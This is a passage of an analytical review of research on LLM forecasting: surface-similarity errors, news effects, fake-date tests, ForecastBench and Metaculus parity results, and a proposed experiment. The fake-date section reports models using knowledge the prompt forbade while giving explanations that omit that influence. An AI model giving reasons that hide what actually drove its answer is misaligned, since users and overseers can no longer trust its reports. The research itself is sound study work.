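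Accuracy measures only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it is little help in judging small probabilities. Brier scores should be more informative, but some of them look wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. A forecaster that is on the right side of 50% for 88% of questions cannot score worse than 0.34. Some of the model's confidence figures were probably the probability that its answer was right, but the scoring treated them as the probability of "yes".

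### The wrong MATS

One question was "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without news, the model assumed MATS was an academic programme that had usually opened applications around March, and gave a probability of 58%. The search engine mostly returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. With these in the prompt, the model reasoned that the show takes place in late March, so registration must open months earlier, and lowered its estimate to 35%. The programme did open applications in March.

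The reasoning about trade shows was sound, but the question was about an academic programme. The programme shares a name with a trucking show, and nothing about the show affects when the programme accepts applications. The model's reasoning included the point that "applications" was an odd word for attending a trade show, but listed it as a reason to answer "no" instead of a clue that the question was about something else. At the end, the model raised its estimate from 30% to 35% in case the question meant a different MATS.

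This is the clearest example of surface similarity in a real forecast, and it began with the search. A search engine that matches words will find the right articles for a famous institution, but a new programme has few articles of its own, so better-known things with similar names can fill the results. The same could happen with an unprecedented event, because there is little coverage of the event itself and plenty of events that sound like it. Surface similarity would then have more influence when precedents are scarce, even if the model treated every article the same way.

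Karkar and Chopra attribute another error to recency bias, or giving too much weight to the latest news. The question, written on 11 June, asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model had no current figure for the index and estimated 34%. Its response also gave a 50–65% chance if the index had already reached 6,000. When given news snippets that put the index at about 6,000, the model raised its estimate to 54%, which is within the range it had given for that level.

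The index did not close above 6,050. One outcome can't show that 54% was too high, but a simple calculation suggests it was. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of a rise of more than 0.8% over two days is a little under 30%. The model called such a move common and gave it a 45–55% chance. The news was relevant, but the model overestimated how often an index moves that far.

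Another question asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, which was close to unprecedented. The model's estimate rose from 12% to 42% after it read the news. Karkar and Chopra describe this as giving too much weight to rumours. They write in the main text that the answer changed to "yes", but it is still "no" in the full response in their appendix. The news snippets also reported that tariffs had recently risen to as much as 145%. A forecaster who had been assuming ordinary tariff levels should have raised their estimate a good deal after reading that. The increase was therefore reasonable, though it is hard to judge whether 42% was too high.

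### Articles that contain the answer

News is most useful when it nearly settles the question. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters was right on 86–94% of questions when the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer and on 26–33% when they did not. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of retrieval, because the press is more likely to mention an outcome in advance when the question is easy. No article can contain the answer to a question about colds in 2040, so a forecaster of such events mostly has to work from passages that don't mention the answer.

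Irrelevant documents can also make forecasts worse. *Dr-CiK* (2026) is a benchmark in which research agents collect documents to improve numerical forecasts. Forecasts improved more when an agent reported more of the supporting evidence and when it avoided distractor documents.

How much a model gains from news also depends on what other information it has. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes removing background text and dated news from numerical forecasting prompts. Without them, the average error of an unguided Llama model rose from 1.04 to 1.16. When the model had rules drawn from earlier forecasts, its error fell slightly instead, from 0.78 to 0.76 with one set of rules and from 0.82 to 0.78 with another. This may be because the rules already contained the useful information from the news, which the model that wrote them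 had read.

The unguided model's situation is like that of someone forecasting an unprecedented event. It relied more on news, as the second part of the hypothesis predicts, but its forecasts also improved, which is consistent with reasonable use of weak evidence.

### Balanced articles still raise estimates

An article that gives no reason to expect an event should not change a forecaster's estimate of its probability. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, included such articles as a control in an experiment with 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench and three forecasting systems built on small models (7 or 8 billion parameters). For each question, they added five placebo articles that covered the topic in a balanced way.

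When one system was run twice with nothing changed, its two forecasts for a question differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of the forecasts moved across 50%. This variation is the noise floor. The placebo articles raised the three systems' average forecasts by 0.029, 0.036 and 0.070.

Two of these increases could be real even though they are smaller than the noise floor of 0.06. The noise floor measures only the size of a change, so a rise of 0.06 and a fall of 0.06 both count as 0.06. In an average over 500 questions, rises and falls of that size mostly cancel, and the remainder should be well under 0.01. A later section explains how to subtract both effects from a result.

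Adding the placebo articles raised the forecasts and made the Brier scores of all three systems worse, from 0.184 to 0.227 in the system with the largest increase. If coverage were a legitimate clue, because newspapers write more about things that may really happen, the higher forecasts should have been more accurate. Only 15% of the events in the sample happened, and the average forecasts were already far above that without the articles.

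Real news had a similar effect. Questions with no retrieved documents received an average forecast of 0.20, while those with three to five received 0.46. This comparison is not entirely fair, because eventful questions attract more coverage. But when one system answered the same 500 questions with and without retrieval, its average forecast was 0.49 with news and 0.33 without. Its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250.

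The news made this system slightly better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. Given a random event of each kind, it would assign the higher probability to the one that happened 72% of the time with news and 71% without. The articles also raised its forecasts in general, and someone who reads only the final probability cannot separate the two effects. For a rare event, the general increase could easily be larger than the event's actual probability.

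### The same statistics with a different date

A model may know a lot about a date, even one that looks like a trivial detail in a prompt. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) wrote pairs of economic forecasting prompts that differed only in their dates. In one pair, the first prompt was set on 15 May 2005 and gave the US central bank's interest rate as 3.0%, economic growth over the past year as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. The second gave the same figures but was set in February 2030. In both, they asked for the interest rate one year later and told the model to use no knowledge of the world after May 2002 apart from the figures provided. A model that followed this instruction would use the same information for both dates, so its forecasts should be the same.

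Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and also asked for forecasts of inflation and growth. They collected 100 answers to each prompt from three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed the test for all three quantities. They also failed a second version of the test that allowed them to use knowledge up to the date of the statistics.

The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. With the true date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession. With the fake date, they gave more weight to inflation. The figures for May 2021 were similar, with growth of 0.4%, inflation of 4.2% and an interest rate of zero. This time the models forecast higher growth with the true date than with the fake one, because they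 identified the period as the recovery from Covid.

Two similar sets of numbers led to opposite adjustments, and each adjustment suited what was happening at the time. Judging by surface similarity would have produced similar adjustments. The date let the models draw on causes that the statistics did not reveal, and a forecaster who knows that it is November 2008 should expect a recession. The models' mistake was to use knowledge that the prompt had ruled out. In an answer dated August 2008, Qwen3 even mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices, most of which came later that year.

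The date itself could also affect a forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that a model might respond to the season, or to years that often appear in science fiction. To check, they kept the statistics fixed and tried different dates, up to 2035, that the models knew nothing about. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the true and fake dates, with exceptions that included some Qwen3 forecasts that varied with the month. Most of the effect in the main test therefore seems to come from the models' knowledge.

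DeepSeek-V3.1 often explained its forecasts for November 2008 without mentioning real events, and its explanations sounded like ordinary reasoning from the statistics. Only the comparison with 2030 suggested that something else had affected the forecasts. A model's stated reasons can therefore omit an influence on its estimate, whether that influence is real knowledge or a misleading resemblance.

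### Updating on a news item

All these tests add or change text and check whether the forecast shifts, but a forecaster can also fail by shifting too little. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared models with the crowd on Metaculus, a website where people forecast the same questions and revise their forecasts over time. They paired questions with news articles, making 1,613 pairs. To find the articles, they treated a new comment under a question as a sign that something might have happened, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one closest to it in meaning.

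Yuan and colleagues asked six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for an estimate before and after they read a news item. The models' estimates moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, in only 22–35% of cases. Picking "up", "down" or "no change" at random would match the crowd a third of the time. The study also found that the models' estimates moved too little.

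The scoring was somewhat unfair to the models. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while any movement by the crowd counted. If the crowd went from 60% to 61%, a model that sensibly stayed at 6 was marked wrong. A measure based on token probabilities, which ignored changes of less than five points, gave similar results, so the coarse scale does not fully explain them. When the researchers asked whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time.

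More news did not help. When the two larger reasoning models saw every item since the question opened, instead of only the latest, they matched the crowd about 3 points less often and were more likely to change their estimates when the crowd had not moved. In the version that asked only for a direction, one model wrongly answered "up" for 278 unchanged forecasts, compared with 221 when it saw a single item. This resembles the general increase that Lu and Zhang found. Showing the models the crowd's forecast made no measurable difference, although it was probably the best evidence they could have had.

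Some of the news articles may have been irrelevant, because the researchers selected them by similarity to a comment. But irrelevant articles cannot explain why the models ignored the crowd's forecast. Small models seem to have trouble judging how much any text should change an estimate, which would cause errors even if every article were relevant.

### Resemblance or misread evidence?

Of these three errors, only the MATS one is a clear case of surface similarity, as the correction each needed helps to show. The MATS error depended entirely on a shared name, so one sentence explaining which MATS the question meant would probably have restored the original estimate. The S&P 500 forecast needed better arithmetic about two-day movements, and without the news, the model would have had to guess where the index stood. The small models in the Metaculus comparison needed to judge better how much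 weight to give a relevant report.

The increase from balanced articles is harder to classify. The models may have treated coverage as evidence that the event was likely, which would count as misread evidence. Bordalo and colleagues propose that people give higher estimates when an event is easier to imagine, and reading about the event may have had the same effect on the models. Or any long text before the question might raise the answer, whatever its subject. Lu and Zhang's placebo articles were all about the topic of the question, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing articles of the same length about an unrelated topic would help, because if they raised forecasts just as much, resemblance would not explain the increase.

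None of these studies compares events that have close precedents with events that have none, so it remains untested whether a misleading article moves an estimate more when the event is new. The MATS example suggests how scarce coverage could let superficially similar articles into a prompt, but it is a single question about a programme with a regular schedule.

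## What forecasting benchmarks show about events without precedent

The experiments so far changed a prompt and recorded how the model's answer changed. Forecasting benchmarks compare a model's answers with what later happened, and usually with skilled people's answers too. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly matched top human forecasters on two of these benchmarks. If they also did so for unprecedented events, surface similarity would at least not make models worse than people at forecasting them. Whether the benchmarks can show this depends on what their questions are about and whether a bad estimate of a rare event would affect the score.

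### How ForecastBench works

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) describes the two types of question on its benchmark. A program uses templates to generate dataset questions from time series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on or forecast future events. Each round has 250 questions of each type.

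For each market question, forecasters also see the probability that the site's users gave the event when the institute put the round together, ten days before the forecasts are due.

Raw Brier scores aren't comparable between forecasters who answered different questions, because some questions are harder than others. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the institute's superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. On market questions, the main leaderboard subtracts the market's own squared error, calculated from the price on the day the forecasts were due. If that price is 30% and the event does not happen, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 20% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05, where a negative score means the forecast was better than the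 market's.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed these scores from the benchmark's public data and code. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market averaged 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

The leaderboard converts the adjusted score to a scale called the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% earns about 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. With an average difficulty of 0.0769 in August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6.

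In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported an index score of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. The superforecasters' score then fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes the fall to a rise in average question difficulty as new questions resolved. Index scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day.

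### The July 2026 parity finding

In July, the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For each system, it calculated a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap in accuracy at least as large as the actual one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. None of these is small enough to reject equal accuracy, but a high p-value can also mean that there were too few questions to detect a real difference.

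Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation needed to compare them with new systems becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the 95% intervals of many entries overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

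Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which do better than individuals in the research Good Judgment cites. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute agrees that the baseline is old.

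The adjustment for difficulty removes only part of the problem. It compares the 2024 superforecasters with the markets of 2024, and new systems with the markets of 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, for instance because traders now use AI, a lead of 0.0173 was easier to achieve then, and the comparison overstates the superforecasters' skill relative to that of the new systems.

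When the Forecasting Research Institute announced an earlier update, a reader objected that the benchmark compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. This comparison may also favour people, because a crowd's median is typically more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines the forecasts of several models.

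### Forecasts made with a market price in view

The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment complains that nobody has explored whether the top systems make their own forecasts or mostly repeat the market's.

Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries beat the market on the questions it answered. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries appeared significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. That is about as many as luck would produce if the 90 entries that might have been as good as the market were all exactly as good.

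Both results are significant when tested separately. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters have one of −0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that separate tests are fair because other people had already named these two. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark was built to include, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for a high ranking based partly on the same questions.

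The main result is that forecasts failed to beat the price on the day they were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt that Dominus describes as the comparison. The newer price is harder to beat. On 3,175 questions with both prices, it had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the older one. The institute defends using the newer price by arguing that systems with web access and other tools can look things up. Even against the older price, only 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries did better, so most would have improved their scores by submitting the price they were given. This count makes no allowance for luck.

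The price also accounts for most of the score in the models that the institute tests itself. It runs them on the same questions with and without the price. The median index was 68.1 with the price (a Brier score of roughly 0.10) and 51.5 without it (roughly 0.24), which is barely better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 (roughly 0.08). These models lack the tools that the leading systems have, so Cassi's system might do much better than 51.5 without a price, but nobody has published that comparison.

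A model that is given a market price can score well even when its own estimate is poor. Suppose the price is 4%, which is also the true probability, and the model's own estimate is 20%. If the model answers with a weighted average that gives the price a weight of 0.9, its answer is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%, or 5.6%. Compared with answering 4%, answering 20% would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.16², or 0.0256, while answering 5.6% worsens it by 0.016², or 0.000256. In general, giving an accurate price a weight of w multiplies the penalty by (1 − w)², which here is a hundredth. Two models whose own estimates are very different can therefore get almost the same score if both give the price a high weight.

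Giving a market price a large weight is usually sensible because it reflects what many people know, unlike the random numbers in the anchoring experiments. Superforecasters used the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. But a person who asks a chatbot about the rate of colds in 2040 typically has no price to supply. The model then has to rely entirely on its own judgement, and the benchmark score doesn't show how good that judgement is without a price.

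According to Bastani and colleagues, Cassi searches for news, combines the forecasts of several models and then compares the result with the market price. If the two differ significantly, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This last step improved the Brier score of an earlier version by nearly 0.01, about twice the newer version's lead over the superforecasters on market questions.

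The evidence that other leading entries copied market prices is circumstantial. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. Dominus warns that resemblance does not prove copying. Half of all market questions had a price below 5% or above 95%, and any competent forecaster would be close to the market on those.

The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system did about as well as the market and, before one decision, reported relying heavily on market-based trackers. A system with web search can look up market prices and use them in its forecasts. That makes it hard to measure how well such systems forecast without those prices, except on questions that no market covers.

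### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs tournaments that hide the best human forecasts from competing AI forecasting programs, or bots. According to Metaculus, ten professional forecasters in the spring 2026 tournament had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with each other. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts, but they could search the web, so they may have found market prices elsewhere for some questions.

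Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten top bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the 99 questions could not affect the selection. When a yes-or-no question resolves "yes", the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is its probability and p is the Pros'. If the Pros said 80% and the bots 79%, the bots score about −1.3. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

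| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from that p-value.

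A score of −20 means that the bots gave what happened about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. In the two seasons of 2026, the ratio was about 99%. This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, because the people are current, they worked together and the bots could not copy them, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The Pros were closer on 64% of the spring questions, and the average was nearly even only because the bots won by larger margins. On the 63 yes-or-no questions, the form that most questions about unprecedented events take, the bots scored −2.5, though Metaculus cautions that such small groups of questions support few conclusions.

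Individual Pros also remain hard to beat. In spring, nine of the ten did better than every bot, and in summer four did.

### How many of the questions lack precedents?

The institute considers Cassi's lead on market questions significant because these questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events. No one has published a count of how many do. The dataset questions are of little use for testing forecasts of unprecedented events, since each comes with a time series of past cases.

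A one-off event may have many precedents. Good Judgment cites two of the institute's examples of market questions: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Each can happen only once, but a forecaster can start from the players' scoring records or a long record of July temperatures. Good Judgment calls them dataset questions dressed up as market questions. Two examples do not show what the other market questions are like, and some on Polymarket or Metaculus surely concern events with no close precedent.

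The examples from Metaculus are similar and include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, the price of petrol in April, and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The most novel example is whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and it was.

Tournament organisers have a practical reason to prefer familiar events. They need an outcome to score a forecast, and most want it within months. All the spring questions on Metaculus resolved between January and May 2026. Forecasts on whether a fifth fundamental force will be discovered by 2035 would go unscored for years. Short deadlines also make it a good guess that nothing will change. Of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament, 67% resolved "no".

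Metaculus's own bots use this pattern. Their prompt says that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a tournament, and it may well explain some of the bots' accuracy. But it doesn't help distinguish the rare event whose causes are already in place from the many that merely sound alarming, and it would lower the estimates for both.

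There is some evidence that skill on ordinary questions does not necessarily carry over to other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, mentions a test from about a year earlier in which the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens first. Many questions about new policies are conditional, such as whether emissions would fall if governments signed an untried treaty. Models have improved a great deal since that test, and the experts Alexander spoke to would not guess whether they now did better on conditional questions than an average smart human.

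The treaty example suggests why high scores on familiar events are weak evidence about whether a model relies on surface similarity. Weighting past treaties by subject instead of incentives moved the estimate from 20% to 22% with fifty close precedents, and from 16% to 65% without them. If the estimates based on incentives were right, weighting by subject would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0004 with the close precedents and by 0.24 without them. If only one question in twenty lacked close precedents, these errors would add just 0.012 to the average score, less than the margin of error of about 0.017 around the superforecasters' score on market questions. A system could therefore reach statistical parity with superforecasters and still make large errors on new events.

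### Why rare events barely affect the score

Unprecedented events with small probabilities are harder still to score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%. One forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%, which is ten times too high. For a true probability q and a forecast p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the same for both forecasters, so their expected scores differ by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The superforecasters' lead over the market is more than 200 times that difference. Going from 16% to 65% in the treaty example was an error of the same size in log-odds, about 2.3, but its penalty is roughly 3,000 times as large.

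The difference is small and takes many questions to appear. Each time the event does not happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores 0.000099 better than the one who said 1%. When it does happen, the forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0179 better, which cancels about 180 of those small gains. If the true probability is 0.1%, one occurrence is expected in 1,000 such questions.

If 100 independent events each have a true probability of 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens, and a forecaster who said 0.1% then rightly scores better than one who gave a higher probability. But if the true probability were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that none happens, and the forecaster who said 0.1% would again score better, even though that estimate was ten times too low. At a true probability of 1%, the chance of seeing no events falls to 5% only after about 300 questions. These figures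 assume that the questions are independent. A hundred questions about different banks failing in the same crisis provide much less information than a hundred about unrelated events.

Metaculus's logarithmic score is much more sensitive to rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, the second scores 230 points lower. Averaged over 99 questions, that is 2.3 points, more than the whole gap between bots and Pros in spring 2026. But a season of 99 questions may include no such event, and then the lower forecast earns 0.9 points more per question, even if 1% is the true probability.

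Even 300 questions would test only the average forecast. A model that gave every event a 0.1% chance could pass, although some events might be a hundred times as likely as others. Distinguishing the more likely events from the less likely ones would require several of them to occur, and so several thousand questions. If surface similarity made some estimates ten times too high and others ten times too low, the errors might never show up in a benchmark score.

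### First occurrences that surprised the forecasters

People also misjudge events that have never happened before. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. The domain experts gave an 8.6% chance. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal result (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

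The experts' odds were four times as high as the superforecasters', which gave them a better Brier score on this question (0.84 versus 0.95). But the two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so this one result is weak evidence that knowledge of the causes beats general forecasting skill when there are no precedents.

One surprise doesn't prove that 2.3% was a bad estimate either. If a forecaster gives 2.3% to many events, about one in 43 of them should happen, and people remember that one better than the other 42. A pattern of errors is stronger evidence. Both groups underestimated AI progress in general but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not simply too cautious about anything new.

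Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the rate of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders overestimated it, by a small amount. Faster progress than expected makes many forecasts wrong at once, so these errors are repeated evidence of one mistake about how quickly AI improves. They provide little evidence about how well the same people would forecast the first pandemic of a new kind.

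There are far fewer AI forecasts from before such surprises, but one comparable case exists. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Alexander, top human and AI superforecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann Hypothesis, on 20 November. He had found the proof with Claude.

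The AI forecasters did no better than the people here, which fits the parity finding. Both were wrong about the surprise, so anyone who checked a model's answer with a superforecaster would have been falsely reassured.

Other forecasts that sound relevant were for different questions. The Metaculus forecast for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% around November 2025. That question is about who or what will solve the next problem, not when, so 38% is compatible with a low probability of a solution in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. A central estimate of 2035 leaves some probability for 2026, but Yudkowsky does not say how much.

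A simple count of past solutions gives a figure close to the 5% forecast. The prizes date from 2000, and by early 2026 mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, a rate of about 4% a year. This reference class covers the right subject, but all its cases are attempts by people, whereas the outcome in 2026 depended on how fast AI was improving at mathematics. A forecaster who relied on the count would have matched the new case to the old ones by topic and missed the change in causes. But Alexander gives no reasons for the 5%, and a forecaster who thought hard about AI progress and underestimated it could have reached the same figure.

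## How dependence on surface similarity could be measured

Forecasting benchmarks need outcomes, and unprecedented events provide few of them. Without outcomes, researchers can still measure how much a model's estimate changes when they add a passage to the prompt. If the passage is worded like the question but has no bearing on the event, the estimate should stay the same, whatever the event's true probability.

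No published study appears to have measured dependence on surface similarity in forecasts while also varying the number of precedents. The design below combines parts of published studies, most of which had other aims. The researcher chooses events with different numbers of precedents, writes passages that vary surface similarity and relevance independently, and has people rate the passages on both. The model then answers each prompt many times, and a regression estimates how much each property affected its answers.

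### The closest published experiment

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" with versions ending in "by the medication". The first event is conceivable and the second is impossible, but "medication" is closer to the topic. For such pairs, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The models did much better when the word that made the sentence impossible was unrelated to the topic, as in "discovered by the stamp".

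In a regression that controlled for how typical the events were and how common the words were, models made more of these errors when the impossible word was more closely related to the rest of the sentence. Increasing model size didn't help, as none of the ten models in a family with up to 12 billion parameters performed above chance on the hardest comparison.

These results concern token probabilities in models without post-training, and relatedness is a reasonable guide to the next word. Texts about diseases often mention medication, so a model that predicts text well should assign the word a higher probability in those texts. This justification doesn't apply when a model answers a question about how likely an event is.

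### Choosing events by their number of precedents

A researcher might start with 60 questions about events, some with no close precedents and others with up to fifty or more. People who know each subject should count the precedents independently, because the count depends on the choice of reference class. If their counts for a question differ widely, it is better to drop the question.

Events without precedents tend to be further in the future and less likely than other events, so a simple comparison may not separate the effect of lacking precedents from the effects of timing and likelihood. Matching the questions by date and by the model's initial estimate reduces this problem. As a similar safeguard, *Free Energy Heuristics* adds 50 control items to its 79 questions about novel or contested situations.

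Invented cases allow tighter control over the precedents available to a model. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for numerical forecasts, varies how many past events the prompt contains. On futures that it classes as novel, the skill score of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past events grew. On futures that replay earlier events, most models' scores barely changed. A researcher could likewise describe an invented group of countries and list none, nine or fifty of their earlier treaties, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Tests on real events are still needed to show how a model uses the cases it remembers from training.

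### Separating similarity from relevance

Take the earlier example of a treaty to limit a manufactured gas, where each country would rather leave the cuts to the others. The researcher needs four kinds of passage about something else that met its target:

| | Relevant to the treaty | Irrelevant to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **High surface similarity** | A cap on another industrial gas, where each country gained by leaving the cuts to others | A theatre's fundraising appeal for a play about a gas treaty |
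| **Low surface similarity** | Quotas for an ocean fishery, where each country gained by overfishing | A theatre's fundraising appeal for a play about a lighthouse keeper |

The two appeals differ only in the subject of the play. If the appeal for the play about a gas treaty raises the forecast more, surface similarity is the likely reason.

Other researchers have built similar contrasts. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into passages that did not answer a search query. For the query "do goldfish grow", one sentence answered in different words, explaining that orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. Another included "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping, so it did not answer the query. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) instead varies whether misleading evidence is weak or strong in 318 medical cases,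 while keeping its type, direction and format the same.

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) crosses three levels of probability with three levels of relevance and collects ratings from people and models. This design is close to what is needed here, but it does not vary surface similarity separately from relevance.

Each passage needs three versions. The appeal or agreement meets its target in one and misses it in another, while the third stops before the result is known and serves as the placebo passage. Four passages with three versions each give 12 prompts per question, and each prompt should start a new conversation. All passages should be about the same length, because Yu and colleagues found that models rated shortened passages as less relevant even when the meaning was unchanged.

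### Why people should rate the passages

The researcher's labels may be wrong. The gas cap, for instance, may be more relevant than the fishery quotas, because factories that make different gases face similar technical problems. People who have not seen the forecasts should therefore rate every passage. One group rates how much the passage resembles the question in words, names, topic and setting, and another rates how much the case it describes should change an estimate.

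Asking how similar two texts are would not isolate surface similarity. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people's overall similarity ratings depended mainly on meaning, but form made a separate contribution.

An easier option is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and whose closeness can be calculated. But embeddings reflect both surface and structural similarity without separating the two. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 18 story problems from Gentner and colleagues. In one problem, a teacher who is refused a pay rise sets fire to the principal's office in revenge. There are two possible matches. In the first, a sailor blows up the captain's cabin after being refused leave. In the second, the sailor tries to blow up the cabin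 out of impatience, before the captain has refused anything. The two matches have almost the same characters and actions, but only the first sailor acts for the same reason as the teacher.

Embeddings from BERT, an older language model, were closer to the correct story than to the incorrect one in 78% of the problems. But the two stories' scores were nearly equal, and the size of the gap was unrelated to how hard people found the problems (a correlation of −0.03). An embedding score therefore contains an unknown amount of structural information. A researcher who used it to measure surface similarity would count part of a model's reasonable response to structure as an error.

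*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) also describes a case in which generic embeddings matched a story to a plot about a zombie outbreak because both contained the word "zombie". The correct match was about an outcast employee who takes drastic measures at work.

Using a language model as the rater would build the suspected weakness, reliance on surface similarity, into the measurement. When Yu and colleagues put the search query at the start of irrelevant passages, the small Gemma model they tested rated most of those passages perfectly relevant. Mistral and Qwen models were less affected. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) reports that models' similarity scores also depend on where in a document a change occurs and on the text around it.

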